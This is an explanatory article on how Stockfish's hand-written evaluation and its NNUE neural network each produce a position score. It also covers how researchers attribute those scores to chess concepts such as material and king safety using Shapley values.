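# Attributing Stockfish's evaluation to chess concepts with Shapley values: the hand-written and neural evaluators compared

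## Why a chess engine's score needs explaining

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that analyses positions and chooses moves. It plays better than any human, and it gives each position a single number for how far one side is ahead. Until 2020 it calculated that number with a hand-written formula, whose terms were based on ideas any club player would recognise. A small "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE) has since replaced the formula. The network made the engine much stronger, but nobody can tell from its weights why one position scores higher than another.

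Researchers have tried to recover some of the lost explanation by working out how much the score depends on concepts that players use, such as extra pieces or an exposed king. One tool is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

### Search and static evaluation

A chess engine combines a search with a static evaluation. The search explores possible sequences of moves, and the static evaluation scores the positions where the search stops, without looking at any further moves. The engine then works backwards from these scores, assuming that White always chooses the highest score and Black the lowest, a procedure called minimax. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, trace the scheme to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess and note that engines still follow it.

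Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between a position that scores +50 for White and one that scores −200. After the second, Black can choose between +20 and +30. Black would pick −200 after the first move and +20 after the second, so White should play the second. The engine therefore reports +20, even though the highest static score in the calculation was +50.

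Engines need a static evaluation because they cannot search to the end of the game. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the starting position allows 20 moves and most middlegame positions many more, so a program that examined every line would get only perhaps eight or ten half-moves deep, even at millions of positions a second. Stockfish searches much deeper by dropping most branches early. At a depth of 50 half-moves, version 15.1 considered about one and a half moves per step on average. The remaining lines still end in positions that need a score.

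Shannon thought that chess probably has no simple and exact evaluating function, but that any good player can make an approximate judgement from the number and kind of pieces, the pawn formation, mobility and so on (quoted in *Chess*, a page of university course notes; Cafiero, 2026).

The score on a player's screen comes from the engine's search. It is roughly the static score of a position several moves ahead, and it can differ greatly from the static score of the position on the board. For example, if it is Black's turn and Black can take White's queen for free, a static count of the pieces still includes the queen, while a search of just one half-move accounts for its capture. Press and Golubev give a more extreme case, in which one side has more material but the other has a forced checkmate. An explanation of the static evaluation covers only the engine's assessment of a position before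 it searches ahead.

### What a centipawn measures

Engines usually give their scores in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Traditionally, a score of +100 meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) notes that many programs report the score from White's point of view, so a plus sign means White is better, while some report it from the point of view of the player to move.

In version 15.1, released in 2022, Stockfish's developers stopped tying the unit of evaluation to the value of a pawn and redefined +100 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The scale had begun to drift from release to release once the neural network supplied the scores. A 50% chance of winning corresponded to 115 centipawns in June 2021 and 167 in July 2022, according to the developers' note on the change, which is reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815*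 (2022).

Chess websites use their own formulas to convert the same scores. Lichess, a large free playing site, converts a score of *s* centipawns into a win chance of 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*s*)), which gives 50% at zero and about 59% at +100. This is compatible with Stockfish's 50% at +100 because the two treat draws differently. Lichess's formula doesn't count draws separately, so it gives a level position 50%, whereas Stockfish's developers do count them separately and read a score of zero as an almost certain draw.

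Each evaluator has its own centipawn scale, so two evaluators can rank a set of positions in the same order but give them quite different scores.

### What the number leaves out

Positions with the same score of +100 for White can need different plans. White may have an extra pawn, with everything else equal. Material may be equal, but Black's king may have too few defenders. White may even be a whole rook ahead, worth about +500, but facing an attack that lowers the score by 400. A player would want to trade pieces in the first position, attack in the second and defend in the third.

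The rest of the engine's output only partly explains the score. Stockfish gives an evaluation and the move it rates best; labels such as "blunder" come from the websites and interfaces used with it. Engines also print the sequence of best moves for both sides, which shows a player what is likely to happen but not which features of the position made it possible. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call engines "silent experts" for this reason.

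Strong players have the same trouble. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026) quotes the five-time world champion Viswanathan Anand, who thinks humans can still disagree with an engine but "have lost the ability to explain why".

### The concepts players use

Chess players explain their judgements to each other in terms of a few recurring features. The most basic is material, the total value of the pieces on the board. Beginners learn to count a pawn as 1, a knight or a bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. If White has a rook, Black has a knight and their other pieces are otherwise equal, White is ahead by the value of two pawns.

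A passed pawn is one that no enemy pawn can block or capture on its way to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen or another piece. A white pawn on a6, when Black has no pawns on the a- and b-files, is two moves from becoming a queen. King safety is about how exposed the king is to attack. A white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is hard to attack, but without the g-pawn, a black rook or queen may attack it along the g-file.

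Mobility is the freedom of the pieces to move, which a program can approximate by counting the safe squares each piece can reach. A knight has eight moves in the middle of an empty board but only two in the corner. Space is a related measure of territory, particularly how much of the centre a side can safely use for its pieces. For example, with white pawns on d5 and e4 against black pawns on d6 and e5, White has more room behind its pawns than Black does.

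### One program with two evaluators

Stockfish's old formula used these same concepts as its terms. The developers kept the formula when they added the network, so it is of more than historical interest. Stockfish's August 2020 announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, describes a program in which either evaluator could supply the scores for the search, with a setting to switch between them. Later that month a developer changed the diagnostic display to print a position's classical, network and final scores together, as Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200822-0858* (2020) records.

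The arrangement lasted seven releases, from Stockfish 12 to Stockfish 16, counting two point releases. Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024, was the first version to use only neural evaluation.

Such a pairing is hard to find elsewhere. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, has a learned evaluator but no hand-written one, and the researchers who looked for human concepts in its network took many of those concepts from Stockfish's formula. Stockfish's open-source code contained both a readable, hand-written evaluator and a learned one, and researchers could score any position with either. The search was the same for both, so a difference in playing strength comes from the evaluation, including the time it takes, since the network is slower to compute.

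The two evaluators don't allow a fully controlled comparison. When the developers removed the hand-written code in July 2023, they wrote that they had kept it "in frozen form" since the network's introduction (*Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux*, 2023). Any comparison after 2020 is therefore between a formula that nobody was improving any more and a network that was still getting better. The program also used both evaluators in ordinary play. From the start, the developers restricted the network to positions with fairly balanced material to save time, according to a change note in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200806-1946* (2020). A researcher who wants to compare the evaluators therefore has to obtain each static score separately.

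*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) examines which human chess concepts the neural network in Stockfish 14.1 has learned and how much each one counts in its evaluation. It also examines where the network's scores differ from those of the hand-written formula, and which concepts account for the difference. Stockfish 14.1 predates the new definition of the centipawn.

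The concepts in these questions are mostly pieces of Stockfish's own code. Pálsson (2024) defends this choice in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, a doctoral thesis that includes the study, by pointing out that programmers based such functions on centuries of chess theory, so the functions can stand in for what people mean. Still, "king safety" here is only the number that one routine computes from weak squares, the pawn shelter and the attacking chances of the enemy pieces. A grandmaster who uses the same words may be weighing something else.

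### One position or many

An attribution measures how much each concept counts by dividing a model's output for a single case, or its behaviour over many cases, among named causes. These two kinds of attribution can give very different results for the same model.

Local attribution explains a single output, which in chess means dividing one position's score among its causes. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) treats the individual pieces as the causes and gives each one a share of White's estimated chance of winning.

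Global attribution explains a pattern across a whole dataset. According to *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026), it usually divides up a measure of how well a model predicts, such as R², the share of the variation in an outcome that the model accounts for. A concept gets a large share if knowing it helps a lot to predict which positions score high and which score low.

Global and local attributions can differ and both be correct. Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of a material term and a king-safety term that vary independently, with standard deviations of 300 and 100 centipawns over many thousands of positions. Variances of independent terms add, so the variance of the score is 300² + 100² = 100,000. Material contributes 90,000 of this, so the global shares are 90% for material and 10% for king safety. Now take one position in which material is equal and Black's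 exposed king is worth +200 centipawns to White. Measured from a level game, the local attribution gives all 200 centipawns to king safety and none to material.

The global shares also depend on the sample. Removing every position with unequal material and repeating the calculation would reduce material's share to zero, even though the evaluator had not changed. A global share also doesn't show which side a concept favours in any one position. King safety's 10%, for example, covers both positions where it favours White and positions where it favours Black.

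Pálsson and Björnsson describe their methods as mostly global, and their Shapley values divide R² over a sample of 100,000 positions. If a concept has a Shapley value of 0.05, it accounts for five percentage points of the variation in scores across the sample. A player cannot use that figure to find out why Stockfish gives a particular position +100. The results are easy to mistake for a breakdown of a single score. Spinnato, for instance, summarises the study as attributing Stockfish's evaluation output to concepts such as material and king safety, which could describe either kind of result.

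## How Stockfish's hand-written evaluation builds its score

The classical evaluation is a sum of 13 terms. Twelve measure features of the position, such as material or king safety. The thirteenth, winnable, adjusts the total of the other twelve.

*Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* gives the formula as

score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₃c₁₃

where each c is the value of a term and each w is its weight. All the weights are 1. This is a fair summary, but the code contains several steps that the formula hides.

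The details below come from a 2022 copy of Stockfish's source code, which is slightly later than version 14.1. The Linux distribution Debian keeps a copy of the Stockfish 12 code from 2020, with the same 13 terms and almost the same calculations for king safety and winnable. Whatever the two copies share is very probably in 14.1 too. Individual bonuses may be a few points off, since the developers kept adjusting them until they froze the formula.

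All these numbers are in the program's internal units. To print a score in pawns, the 2022 code divides it by the endgame value of a pawn.

### The 13 terms

For most terms, the code calculates a value for each side and subtracts Black's from White's. At the end, it reverses the sign of the total if Black is to move.

| Term | What it computes |
|---|---|
| Material | The value of each piece, adjusted for the square it stands on |
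| Winnable | A correction for how hard the advantage is to convert into a win |
| Passed pawns | Bonuses for pawns that enemy pawns can't stop, depending on how far they have advanced and how safe the path is |
| Imbalance | Corrections for particular combinations of pieces, such as a pair of bishops |
| Mobility | How many useful squares each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks |
| King safety | The pawn cover around the king, minus the danger from enemy pieces |
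| Threats | Attacks on enemy pieces, especially undefended ones or ones worth more than the attacker |
| Space | Safe squares on the four central files, on a side's own second to fourth ranks |
| Pawns | Penalties for isolated, doubled and backward pawns, and bonuses for pawns that support each other |
| Knights | Bonuses for strong squares and for standing behind a pawn, and a penalty for distance from the king |
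| Bishops | Much the same as for knights, plus a penalty for own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour |
| Rooks | Bonuses for files without own pawns, and a penalty for a rook that its own king traps |
| Queens | A penalty if an enemy rook or bishop would attack the queen once the piece between them moved |

The last four terms are narrower than their names imply. Stockfish counts a knight's value under material, its freedom of movement under mobility, and its part in an attack under king safety. The knights term covers only what is left, such as a bonus for a knight on an outpost, which is an advanced square that enemy pawns can't attack.

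The queens term is narrower still, with only the one penalty. In both copies of the code, only rooks earn a bonus on open files, although *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* states that queens do too.

Mobility is closer to what a player would expect. The code counts the squares a piece attacks, excluding those attacked by enemy pawns or occupied by the side's own king, queen or blocked pawns, and looks up the score for that count in a table. In the middlegame, a count of zero for a knight lowers its side's score by 62 points, and a count of eight raises it by 37.

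### Separate values for the middlegame and the endgame

Almost every bonus and penalty has separate middlegame and endgame values. A bishop that controls the centre along a long diagonal earns 45 points in the middlegame and nothing in the endgame. Space also has no endgame value. The basic penalty for an isolated pawn, one with no friendly pawns on the neighbouring files, is 1 point in the middlegame but 20 in the endgame.

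The code adds up the middlegame values and the endgame values separately and then takes a weighted average of the two totals. The weight depends on the *game phase*, which Stockfish's material file calculates from the total value of the pieces other than pawns. Above an upper limit, only the middlegame total counts; below a lower limit, only the endgame total does. Between the limits the weight changes in a straight line. A thread on the TalkChess forum, *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, gives the limits as 15,258 and 3,915. If *M* is the value of the remaining pieces, the middlegame weight is then

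p = (M − 3,915) / (15,258 − 3,915)

and, before any correction for winnable, the score is p × middlegame total + (1 − p) × endgame total.

Suppose White's advantages add up to +40 in the middlegame and +120 in the endgame. With most of the pieces still on the board, p might be 0.75, which gives a score of 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 120 = 60. If the players then trade pieces until p is 0.25, without changing either total, the score rises to 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 120 = 100 because the position is closer to an endgame.

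Averaging each term and then adding the results gives the same answer as adding the terms and then averaging. Pálsson and Björnsson can therefore use a single number for each term, and they treat the two phases as irrelevant to their purposes.

### Material includes the placement of pieces

The material term combines the usual piece values with *piece-square tables*, which list a bonus or penalty for each kind of piece on each square. The program keeps a running sum of these values and updates it whenever a piece moves.

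The material term also depends on where the pieces stand. Suppose a knight is worth 800 points, with a penalty of 100 in the corner and a bonus of 40 in the centre (these numbers are invented). Moving it from the corner to the centre raises the material term by 140 without any capture. The term therefore includes some of what a player would call good development, so when an attribution assigns material a large share of the score, part of that share comes from piece placement.

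Imbalance depends only on how many pieces of each kind the two sides have. Its formula multiplies these counts in pairs, so the value of a piece can depend on what else is on the board. In the middlegame, a pair of bishops earns a basic bonus of 1,419 / 16, or about 89 points. Each friendly pawn adds about 6 points to the pair's value, and a friendly queen subtracts about 13. Because material and imbalance both come from the piece counts, they tend to change together after a capture.

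### King safety squares the danger

Stockfish's king-safety score starts with the pawns. The pawn code checks the king's file and the files on either side of it, adds a value for each friendly pawn according to how far it has advanced, and subtracts a value for enemy pawns coming the other way. For a white king on g1, the table of friendly pawns gives +64 for a pawn on g2, +32 for one on g3 and −55 for no pawn on the file, so losing the g2-pawn lowers the score from this table by 119 points. If the king can still castle, the code uses the shelter it would have after castling if that is better.

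Next, the code adds up a quantity called king danger. The main inputs are:

| Input | Effect on king danger |
|---|---|
| Pieces attacking the area around the king | Number of attackers × the sum of their weights (knight 76, bishop 46, rook 45, queen 14) |
| Each weak square in that area | +183 |
| A safe check available to a rook, knight, queen or bishop | +1,071, +805, +730 or +650, and more if that kind of piece has several |
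| Each square from which the enemy could give only an unsafe check | +148 |
| Each piece that blocks an attack on the king | +98 |
| Each attack on a square next to the king | +69 |
| The enemy has no queen | −873 |
| A knight helps to guard a square next to the king | −100 |
| Pawn shelter | Minus three quarters of its middlegame value |

A square is weak if the enemy attacks it and it is either undefended or defended only once, by the king or queen. King safety also takes the difference in mobility between the two sides as an input, so mobility affects the score both directly and through king safety.

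The first row of the table already makes attackers add more danger together than they would separately, because it multiplies the sum of their weights by the number of attackers. A knight alone adds 76 points, a knight and a rook add 2 × (76 + 45) = 242, and a knight, a rook and a bishop add 3 × (76 + 45 + 46) = 501.

Then comes another non-linear step. If the danger is above 100, the code subtracts danger² / 4,096 from the middlegame score and danger / 16 from the endgame score:

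| King danger | Middlegame penalty | Endgame penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 61 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 244 | 62 |
| 2,000 | 976 | 125 |

Doubling the danger quadruples the middlegame penalty. This suits chess, where one attacking piece is usually harmless but four can be decisive. It also makes queens very important. If the danger is 1,000 and the attacker loses their queen, the 873-point deduction lowers the danger to 127 and the penalty from 244 to about 4, even before the queen's own attacks are subtracted.

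Comments in the 2022 code estimate how many Elo rating points some of these inputs add to the engine's playing strength. The deduction for a missing queen has the highest estimate, about 24 Elo, followed by weak squares at about 15 and the number and weight of the attackers at about 10.

All of this happens inside the king-safety term, which adds a single number to the final sum. So the score can still be linear in the 13 terms even though it is far from linear in the positions of the pieces.

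### Passed pawns depend on the path ahead

The code's definition of a passed pawn is wider than the usual one. It includes some pawns that an enemy pawn could still stop, such as a pawn that could immediately capture the only enemy pawns in its way. A pawn with a friendly pawn in front of it on the same file doesn't count as passed.

The basic bonus rises steeply as the pawn advances:

| Rank | Middlegame | Endgame |
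|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 2 | 38 |
| 3rd | 15 | 36 |
| 4th | 22 | 50 |
| 5th | 64 | 81 |
| 6th | 166 | 184 |
| 7th | 284 | 269 |

From the fourth rank on, the code adjusts the bonus according to the kings' positions and the safety of the squares ahead. Both adjustments use a multiplier *w*, which rises from 2 on the fourth rank to 7, 12 and 17 on the fifth, sixth and seventh.

In an example position, White has a pawn on a6 and a king on b6, and Black has a king on e6 and a rook on h5. The pawn is on the sixth rank, so its basic bonus is 166 in the middlegame and 184 in the endgame, and *w* is 12.

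The kings affect only the endgame value. The next square, a7, is four king moves from the black king and one from the white king. The code multiplies the first distance by 19/4 and the second by 2, then takes the difference, 19 − 2 = 17. It multiplies this by *w* and adds the result, 204, to the endgame value. The code then subtracts 12 for each of the two moves the white king needs to reach a8. The endgame value is now 184 + 204 − 24 = 364.

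The code then scores the pawn's path. If no black piece attacks or occupies a7, a8, b7 or b8, the pawn gets 36 points, plus 5 because the white king defends a7. The code multiplies this total by *w* and adds the result, 41 × 12 = 492, to both values. The pawn is then worth 658 in the middlegame and 856 in the endgame.

Now Black plays the rook to h7, where it attacks a7 along an empty rank. The 36 points disappear and only the 5 for the defended square remain, so the path is worth 60 instead of 492. The pawn hasn't moved and is still passed, but the passed-pawn term falls by about two thirds in the middlegame, to 226, and by about half in the endgame, to 424.

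### Winnable adjusts the total of the other terms

Some advantages are hard to win with. For example, an extra pawn often isn't enough to win if all the pawns are on one side of the board. The Winnable term adjusts the score for this. The code calculates it last because it depends on the total of all the other terms.

The first step is to compute a number called complexity:

complexity = 9 × passed pawns + 12 × pawns + 9 × outflanking + 21 × (pawns on both flanks) + 24 × (infiltration) + 51 × (no pieces left except kings and pawns) − 43 × (almost unwinnable) − 110

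The pawn counts cover both sides, and each condition in brackets counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. Outflanking is the distance in files between the two kings, plus the white king's rank, minus the black king's rank. The 2020 code instead subtracts the distance in ranks from the distance in files, which gives the same result unless the white king is further up the board than the black king. Infiltration means at least one king has crossed the middle of the board. A position is almost unwinnable if outflanking is negative and the pawns aren't on both flanks.

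Let *mg* and *eg* be the middlegame and endgame totals of the other 12 terms. The code computes two adjustments:

u = sign(mg) × min(0, max(complexity + 50, −|mg|))

v = sign(eg) × max(complexity, −|eg|)

It adds *u* to the middlegame total and *v* to the endgame total. The sign function gives +1 if White is ahead, −1 if Black is ahead and 0 if the total is zero, so the adjustment always applies to the side with the advantage. The limits −|mg| and −|eg| stop the adjustment from giving the advantage to the other side.

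Finally, the code multiplies the adjusted endgame total by a scale factor *s*, which is 1 in normal positions and usually lower in endings that tend to be drawn. These include endings where each side has one bishop and the bishops move on squares of opposite colours, and some endings with one rook each. Written as a pair of values like the other terms, winnable is

middlegame: u

endgame: (eg + v) × s − eg

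The code defines winnable as the total after the adjustment minus the total before it, so adding it to the other 12 terms gives the adjusted total.

An example shows how much it depends on the other terms. White's king is on g1 and Black's on g8, there are seven pawns spread over both flanks, none of them passed, and both sides still have pieces. Outflanking is 0 + 1 − 8 = −7, so the complexity is 84 − 63 + 21 − 110 = −68. Ignoring the scale factor, these are the endgame values for four different totals:

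| Total of the other 12 terms | Winnable | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|
| +200 | −68 | +132 |
| +50 | −50 | 0 |
| −50 | +50 | 0 |
| −200 | +68 | −132 |

The pawns and kings are the same in every row, and only the total changes. Suppose a better square for a knight raises the material term in the second row by 10. The total rises to +60, but winnable falls to −60, so the adjusted endgame total is still zero.

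Winnable can also make an advantage bigger. In an ending with only kings and ten pawns, where the pawns are spread over both flanks, none is passed, the white king is on d5 and the black king is on d7, the complexity is 120 − 18 + 21 + 24 + 51 − 110 = 88. If the other terms give White a one-point lead, winnable raises the score from 1 to 89, and if they give Black a one-point lead, it lowers the score from −1 to −89. A two-point change in any other term can therefore change the adjusted total by 178.

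So winnable isn't an independent concept, although it enters the sum as a separate term. It depends partly on the pawns and kings, and partly on material, king safety and everything else in the total. This makes it hard to say how much of a score is due to winnable and how much to the terms it adjusts.

### Positions where the code skips terms

A comment in a slightly later copy of Stockfish's code describes the classical evaluation as "much less accurate but faster" than the network. Some of that speed comes from not calculating every term.

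After material, imbalance and pawns, the code checks whether one side is far ahead. If so, it skips to winnable and leaves the other terms at zero. A second check, after king safety and passed pawns, can skip threats and space. A king-safety value of zero can therefore mean either that the kings are equally safe or that the code skipped the term because one side was far ahead. Stockfish's diagnostic display, which prints the terms one by one, uses the same shortcuts.

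For some endings with very few pieces, such as a lone king against a rook, a specialised function replaces the whole sum. The classical evaluation also doesn't apply when a king is in check. In all other positions, the code rounds the final score towards zero to a multiple of 16, so even a complete set of terms doesn't add up exactly to the score.

### Why the weights don't show importance

All 13 weights in Stockfish's hand-written evaluation are 1.0, so unlike the weights in many linear models, they don't indicate how much each term matters. Pálsson explains that earlier tuning already gave the terms suitable scales, so they need no further weighting. The material term can run into the thousands, king safety and passed pawns into the hundreds, and the other terms are typically smaller.

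The weights are partly arbitrary because they depend on how each term is scaled. The developers could have divided every king-safety value by ten and given the term a weight of 10, and Stockfish would have played exactly the same moves. A term's effect on the score depends on the size of its weight times its value, and on how much that product varies from one position to another.

The terms also overlap. King safety uses mobility, imbalance uses the same piece counts as material, and winnable uses the total score, so even a full list of how much each term varies wouldn't settle how to divide the credit.

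### A vocabulary for studying other chess programs

Researchers have also used these terms to look for chess concepts in neural networks. They need a concept's value in many thousands of positions, which would take a chess expert far too long to supply by hand. Stockfish's code can calculate them automatically.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used the terms in this way, together with other concepts, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. According to Pálsson and Björnsson's summary of the results, AlphaZero's network represented many of the concepts, and learned material early in training and subtler ideas later. McGrath and colleagues also compared the importance of the concepts by fitting a linear model to predict AlphaZero's output from them.

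Pálsson and Björnsson call the terms their "explaining vocabulary". They added some simpler yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a side has doubled pawns or connected rooks. These are easier to interpret than the classical terms because a player can check them by looking at the board.

A ready-made vocabulary also limits what researchers can find. A network can evaluate attacks well without matching Stockfish's king-safety term. Conversely, because the Winnable term depends on the total score, a researcher could find traces of it in a network that only estimates accurately which side is ahead.

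*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) looks for human concepts in a newer kind of chess-playing network, the transformer, which is also the type behind modern language models. Its tests recognised human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but the match was weaker in the deeper ones. Accuracy also fell significantly in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions and so makes memorised openings useless.

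## How Stockfish's neural network builds its score

The inputs to Stockfish's neural network record only where the pieces stand. The network turns them into a score using about 23 million weights, which a training program set automatically. It has no terms for king safety, passed pawns or any other chess concept.

The network in Stockfish 14.1 has these parts:

| Part | Size |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 22,528 for each side, at most 32 of them switched on |
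| First layer | 1,024 sums for each side |
| Second layer | 8 numbers |
| Third layer | 32 numbers |
| Output | 1 number |
| Direct path from the inputs to the output | 8 values for each input |

The layer sizes come from two change notes by Stockfish's developers, which Chess Engines Diary (2021) and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021) reproduce. The number of inputs comes from Stockfish's code. Stockfish's layer code from 2022 has 16 numbers in the second layer, but that code is for a later network.

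### Each input pairs a king with a piece

Every input is either 1 or 0. For example, an input might be 1 if a player's king is on g1 and their knight is on f3, and 0 otherwise. This input format is called HalfKAv2_hm.

The program describes each position twice, once from White's side and once from Black's. Each description labels pieces "mine" or "theirs" instead of white or black, and the program flips the board in Black's description so that Black's pawns also move up the board. The network can then use the same weights for both sides. If a side's own king is on files a to d, the program also mirrors the board left to right, which puts the king on files e to h.

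That leaves 32 possible squares for the king. Each is combined with 64 squares and 11 kinds of piece: five of the player's own, five of the enemy's, and one shared by the two kings. The total is 32 × 11 × 64 = 22,528 inputs.

Because the network's inputs pair each piece with the king's square, the same piece can count differently depending on where the king is. An enemy queen on h3 has one set of weights when the king is on g1 and another when it is on e2. The classical evaluation needed a long routine to connect the attackers with the king. The network's inputs already include this connection, but they don't indicate which combinations are dangerous.

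The network's inputs don't include whether a king can still castle or whether a pawn has just moved two squares and can be captured *en passant*. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* points this out for the 2020 network, and it is also true of Stockfish 14.1. The classical king-safety term uses the right to castle, so the network can't reproduce that term exactly.

### A move changes only a few inputs

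The first layer computes 1,024 sums for White's view of the board and 1,024 for Black's. Each sum starts at a fixed number and adds one weight for every input that is switched on. With 32 pieces on the board, this takes 32 × 1,024 additions per view, or 65,536 in total.

The program rarely has to do all of them. Suppose the kings are on g1 and g8 and White moves a knight from f3 to g5. In White's view, the input for "my king on g1, my knight on f3" switches off and the one for "my king on g1, my knight on g5" switches on. In Black's view the board is flipped, so Black's king is on g1 and an enemy knight moves from f6 to g4, which again switches one input off and another on.

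Say one of White's sums was 37 before the move, and the weights for the knight are 12 on f3 and −5 on g5 (these numbers are invented). The new sum is

37 − 12 + (−5) = 20

The program does the same for White's other 1,023 sums and for Black's 1,024. This requires 4,096 additions and subtractions instead of 65,536. A capture requires 6,144, because removing the captured piece changes one more input in each view.

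King moves take more computation. Every input in a side's own view includes its king's square, so when the king moves, the program has to recalculate that side's sums from scratch. In the opponent's view, the king is just another piece, and the quick update still works.

This is why the network is called "efficiently updatable". Without such updates, a large first layer would be too slow for an engine that makes and takes back millions of moves a second. Even so, cp4space estimates that the 2020 network slowed Stockfish from about 100 million positions a second to 50 million.

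### Clipping lets the pieces interact

The network adds weights and clips the sums, so any sum below 0 becomes 0 and any sum above 127 becomes 127. Without this clipping, each piece would have a fixed value for given positions of the kings, whatever else was on the board.

A made-up example shows how clipping could help to represent a passed pawn. White has a pawn on a6, and only a black pawn on a7 or b7 could still stop it. Suppose one of the 1,024 sums gets +100 from the white pawn and −100 from a black pawn on either square:

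| Black pawns | Sum | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| None on a7 or b7 | 100 | 100 |
| One on a7 or b7 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | −100 | 0 |

The clipped number is now positive only if the pawn is passed. The network has no input for "passed pawn", but it can build an equivalent from three ordinary inputs. Concept probing tests whether the network does this for a given concept by trying to predict the concept from clipped numbers like this one.

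After clipping, the program joins the two sets of 1,024 numbers, starting with the set for the player to move. The second layer reduces these 2,048 numbers to 8, and the third expands them to 32. The program also clips the results of each of these layers. The output layer combines the 32 numbers into a single number, from the point of view of the player to move.

### Eight buckets and a direct path

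Stockfish has eight versions of the layers after the first, and chooses between them by the number of pieces on the board:

bucket = (number of pieces − 1) / 4, rounded down

The piece count includes pawns and kings, so the starting position is in bucket 7 and a position with four pieces or fewer is in bucket 0. The program runs only one version for each position, so having eight adds almost no time.

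The buckets serve a similar purpose to the separate middlegame and endgame values in the classical evaluation. But the classical code shifts gradually from one value to the other, while the network switches abruptly to a different set of weights when a capture takes the position into a new bucket.

The direct path skips the later layers. Each input has eight values, one per bucket. The program sums the active inputs' values for the current bucket and adds the total to the later layers' result. This works much like the classical piece-square tables, except that there is a separate table for each combination of the 32 king squares and eight buckets, or 256 in all.

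According to the May 2021 note in Chess Engines Diary, the direct path lets the network learn piece values more directly. The previous network's scores were too close to zero when one side was far ahead in material. Clipping is a likely reason, because it limits the size of the later layers' outputs.

According to the same note, the developers did give the network a chess concept, the values of the pieces. At the start of training, they set the values on the direct path to the classical piece values, so a queen was already worth more than a pawn. Training could then change these values.

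Stockfish's developers call the direct path "material" and the output of the later layers "positional". These labels are approximate, because the direct path also depends on where the pieces and the king stand, and the later layers can also learn about material.

### What the network learns to predict

The training program gives the network positions that an engine has already scored by searching ahead and adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to those scores. The network is thus trained to estimate the score a search would give, without searching.

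This pushes the network to learn some tactics. If Black can take White's queen without losing anything in return, the target score already reflects the loss, and the network can match that score only by detecting the threat from the placement of the pieces.

The May 2021 network was trained on 64 billion positions, which Stockfish generated and scored with the network it was using at the time. The file names suggest search depths of eight to ten half-moves. According to Next Chess Move, the developers trained the first network with the 14.1 design in August, in two stages. The first stage used the depth-9 file from May, and the target was the search score alone. The second used a different dataset, and the target was a weighted average of the search score (80%) and the result of the game the position came from (20%).

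From each stage, the developers kept the version of the network that played best rather than the one that predicted the scores most accurately. Good play depends mainly on ranking positions correctly, so this choice doesn't guarantee that +200 means exactly twice as much as +100.

The network may also have inherited parts of the classical evaluation. According to cp4space, the classical version of Stockfish scored the training positions for the early networks. Later networks learned from scores produced by earlier networks. If the network and the classical terms value passed pawns similarly, for example, this may be because both values are accurate, or because the network learned part of the classical formula through its training data.

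According to Stockfish's 2021 announcement of version 14, the developers trained the network on billions of positions scored by Stockfish and billions scored by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned from games against itself.

### From shogi to Stockfish

Yu Nasu invented this kind of network in 2018 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Stockfish NNUE*, an archived page from a chess programming wiki, describes how it came to be used in Stockfish. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote a leading shogi engine, predicted that the network could make Stockfish about 100 points stronger. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, known online as Nodchip, built it into Stockfish 10 as a proof of concept.

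The official program adopted the network in August 2020. Stockfish's announcement reported a gain of more than 80 Elo, enough to score about 61% against the old version. In one test of 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo. In another test, with longer games on eight processor threads, the gain was about 89 Elo. The network therefore more than made up for the slower search. Stockfish 12, released that September, used it by default.

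The design changed quickly over the next year:

| | Stockfish 12 | Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 14.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs for each side | 41,024 | 45,056 | 22,528 |
| First-layer sums for each side | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
| Second and third layers | 32 and 32 | 16 and 32 | 8 and 32 |
| Buckets and direct path | No | Yes | Yes |

According to the Stockfish 14.1 release note, the new network and improvements to the search together added about 17 Elo over version 14.

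During this period the program still used the classical evaluation for lopsided positions, choosing one evaluator or the other rather than averaging them. In August 2020 the developers made the choice depend on the number of pawns as well, because positions with more pawns are usually harder to evaluate, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200809-1926* (2020). In May 2021 they raised the main threshold from 682 to 800 so that the network handled more positions, expecting its more accurate evaluations to make up for the lost speed (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20210526-2321*, 2021).

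Stockfish's release notes list the removal of the classical evaluation under version 16.1, released on 24 February 2024. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* page names version 16 as the first release without it, but that version came out on 30 June 2023, before the developers removed the code in July.

Stockfish's wiki, quoted in the Lichess forum thread *SF wiki exploration*, dates the removal of the classical evaluation to August 2023. That date is probably a month too late, since players on the TalkChess forum were already discussing the removal on 20 July. The wiki also estimates that the classical evaluation was about 250 Elo weaker than the network by then.

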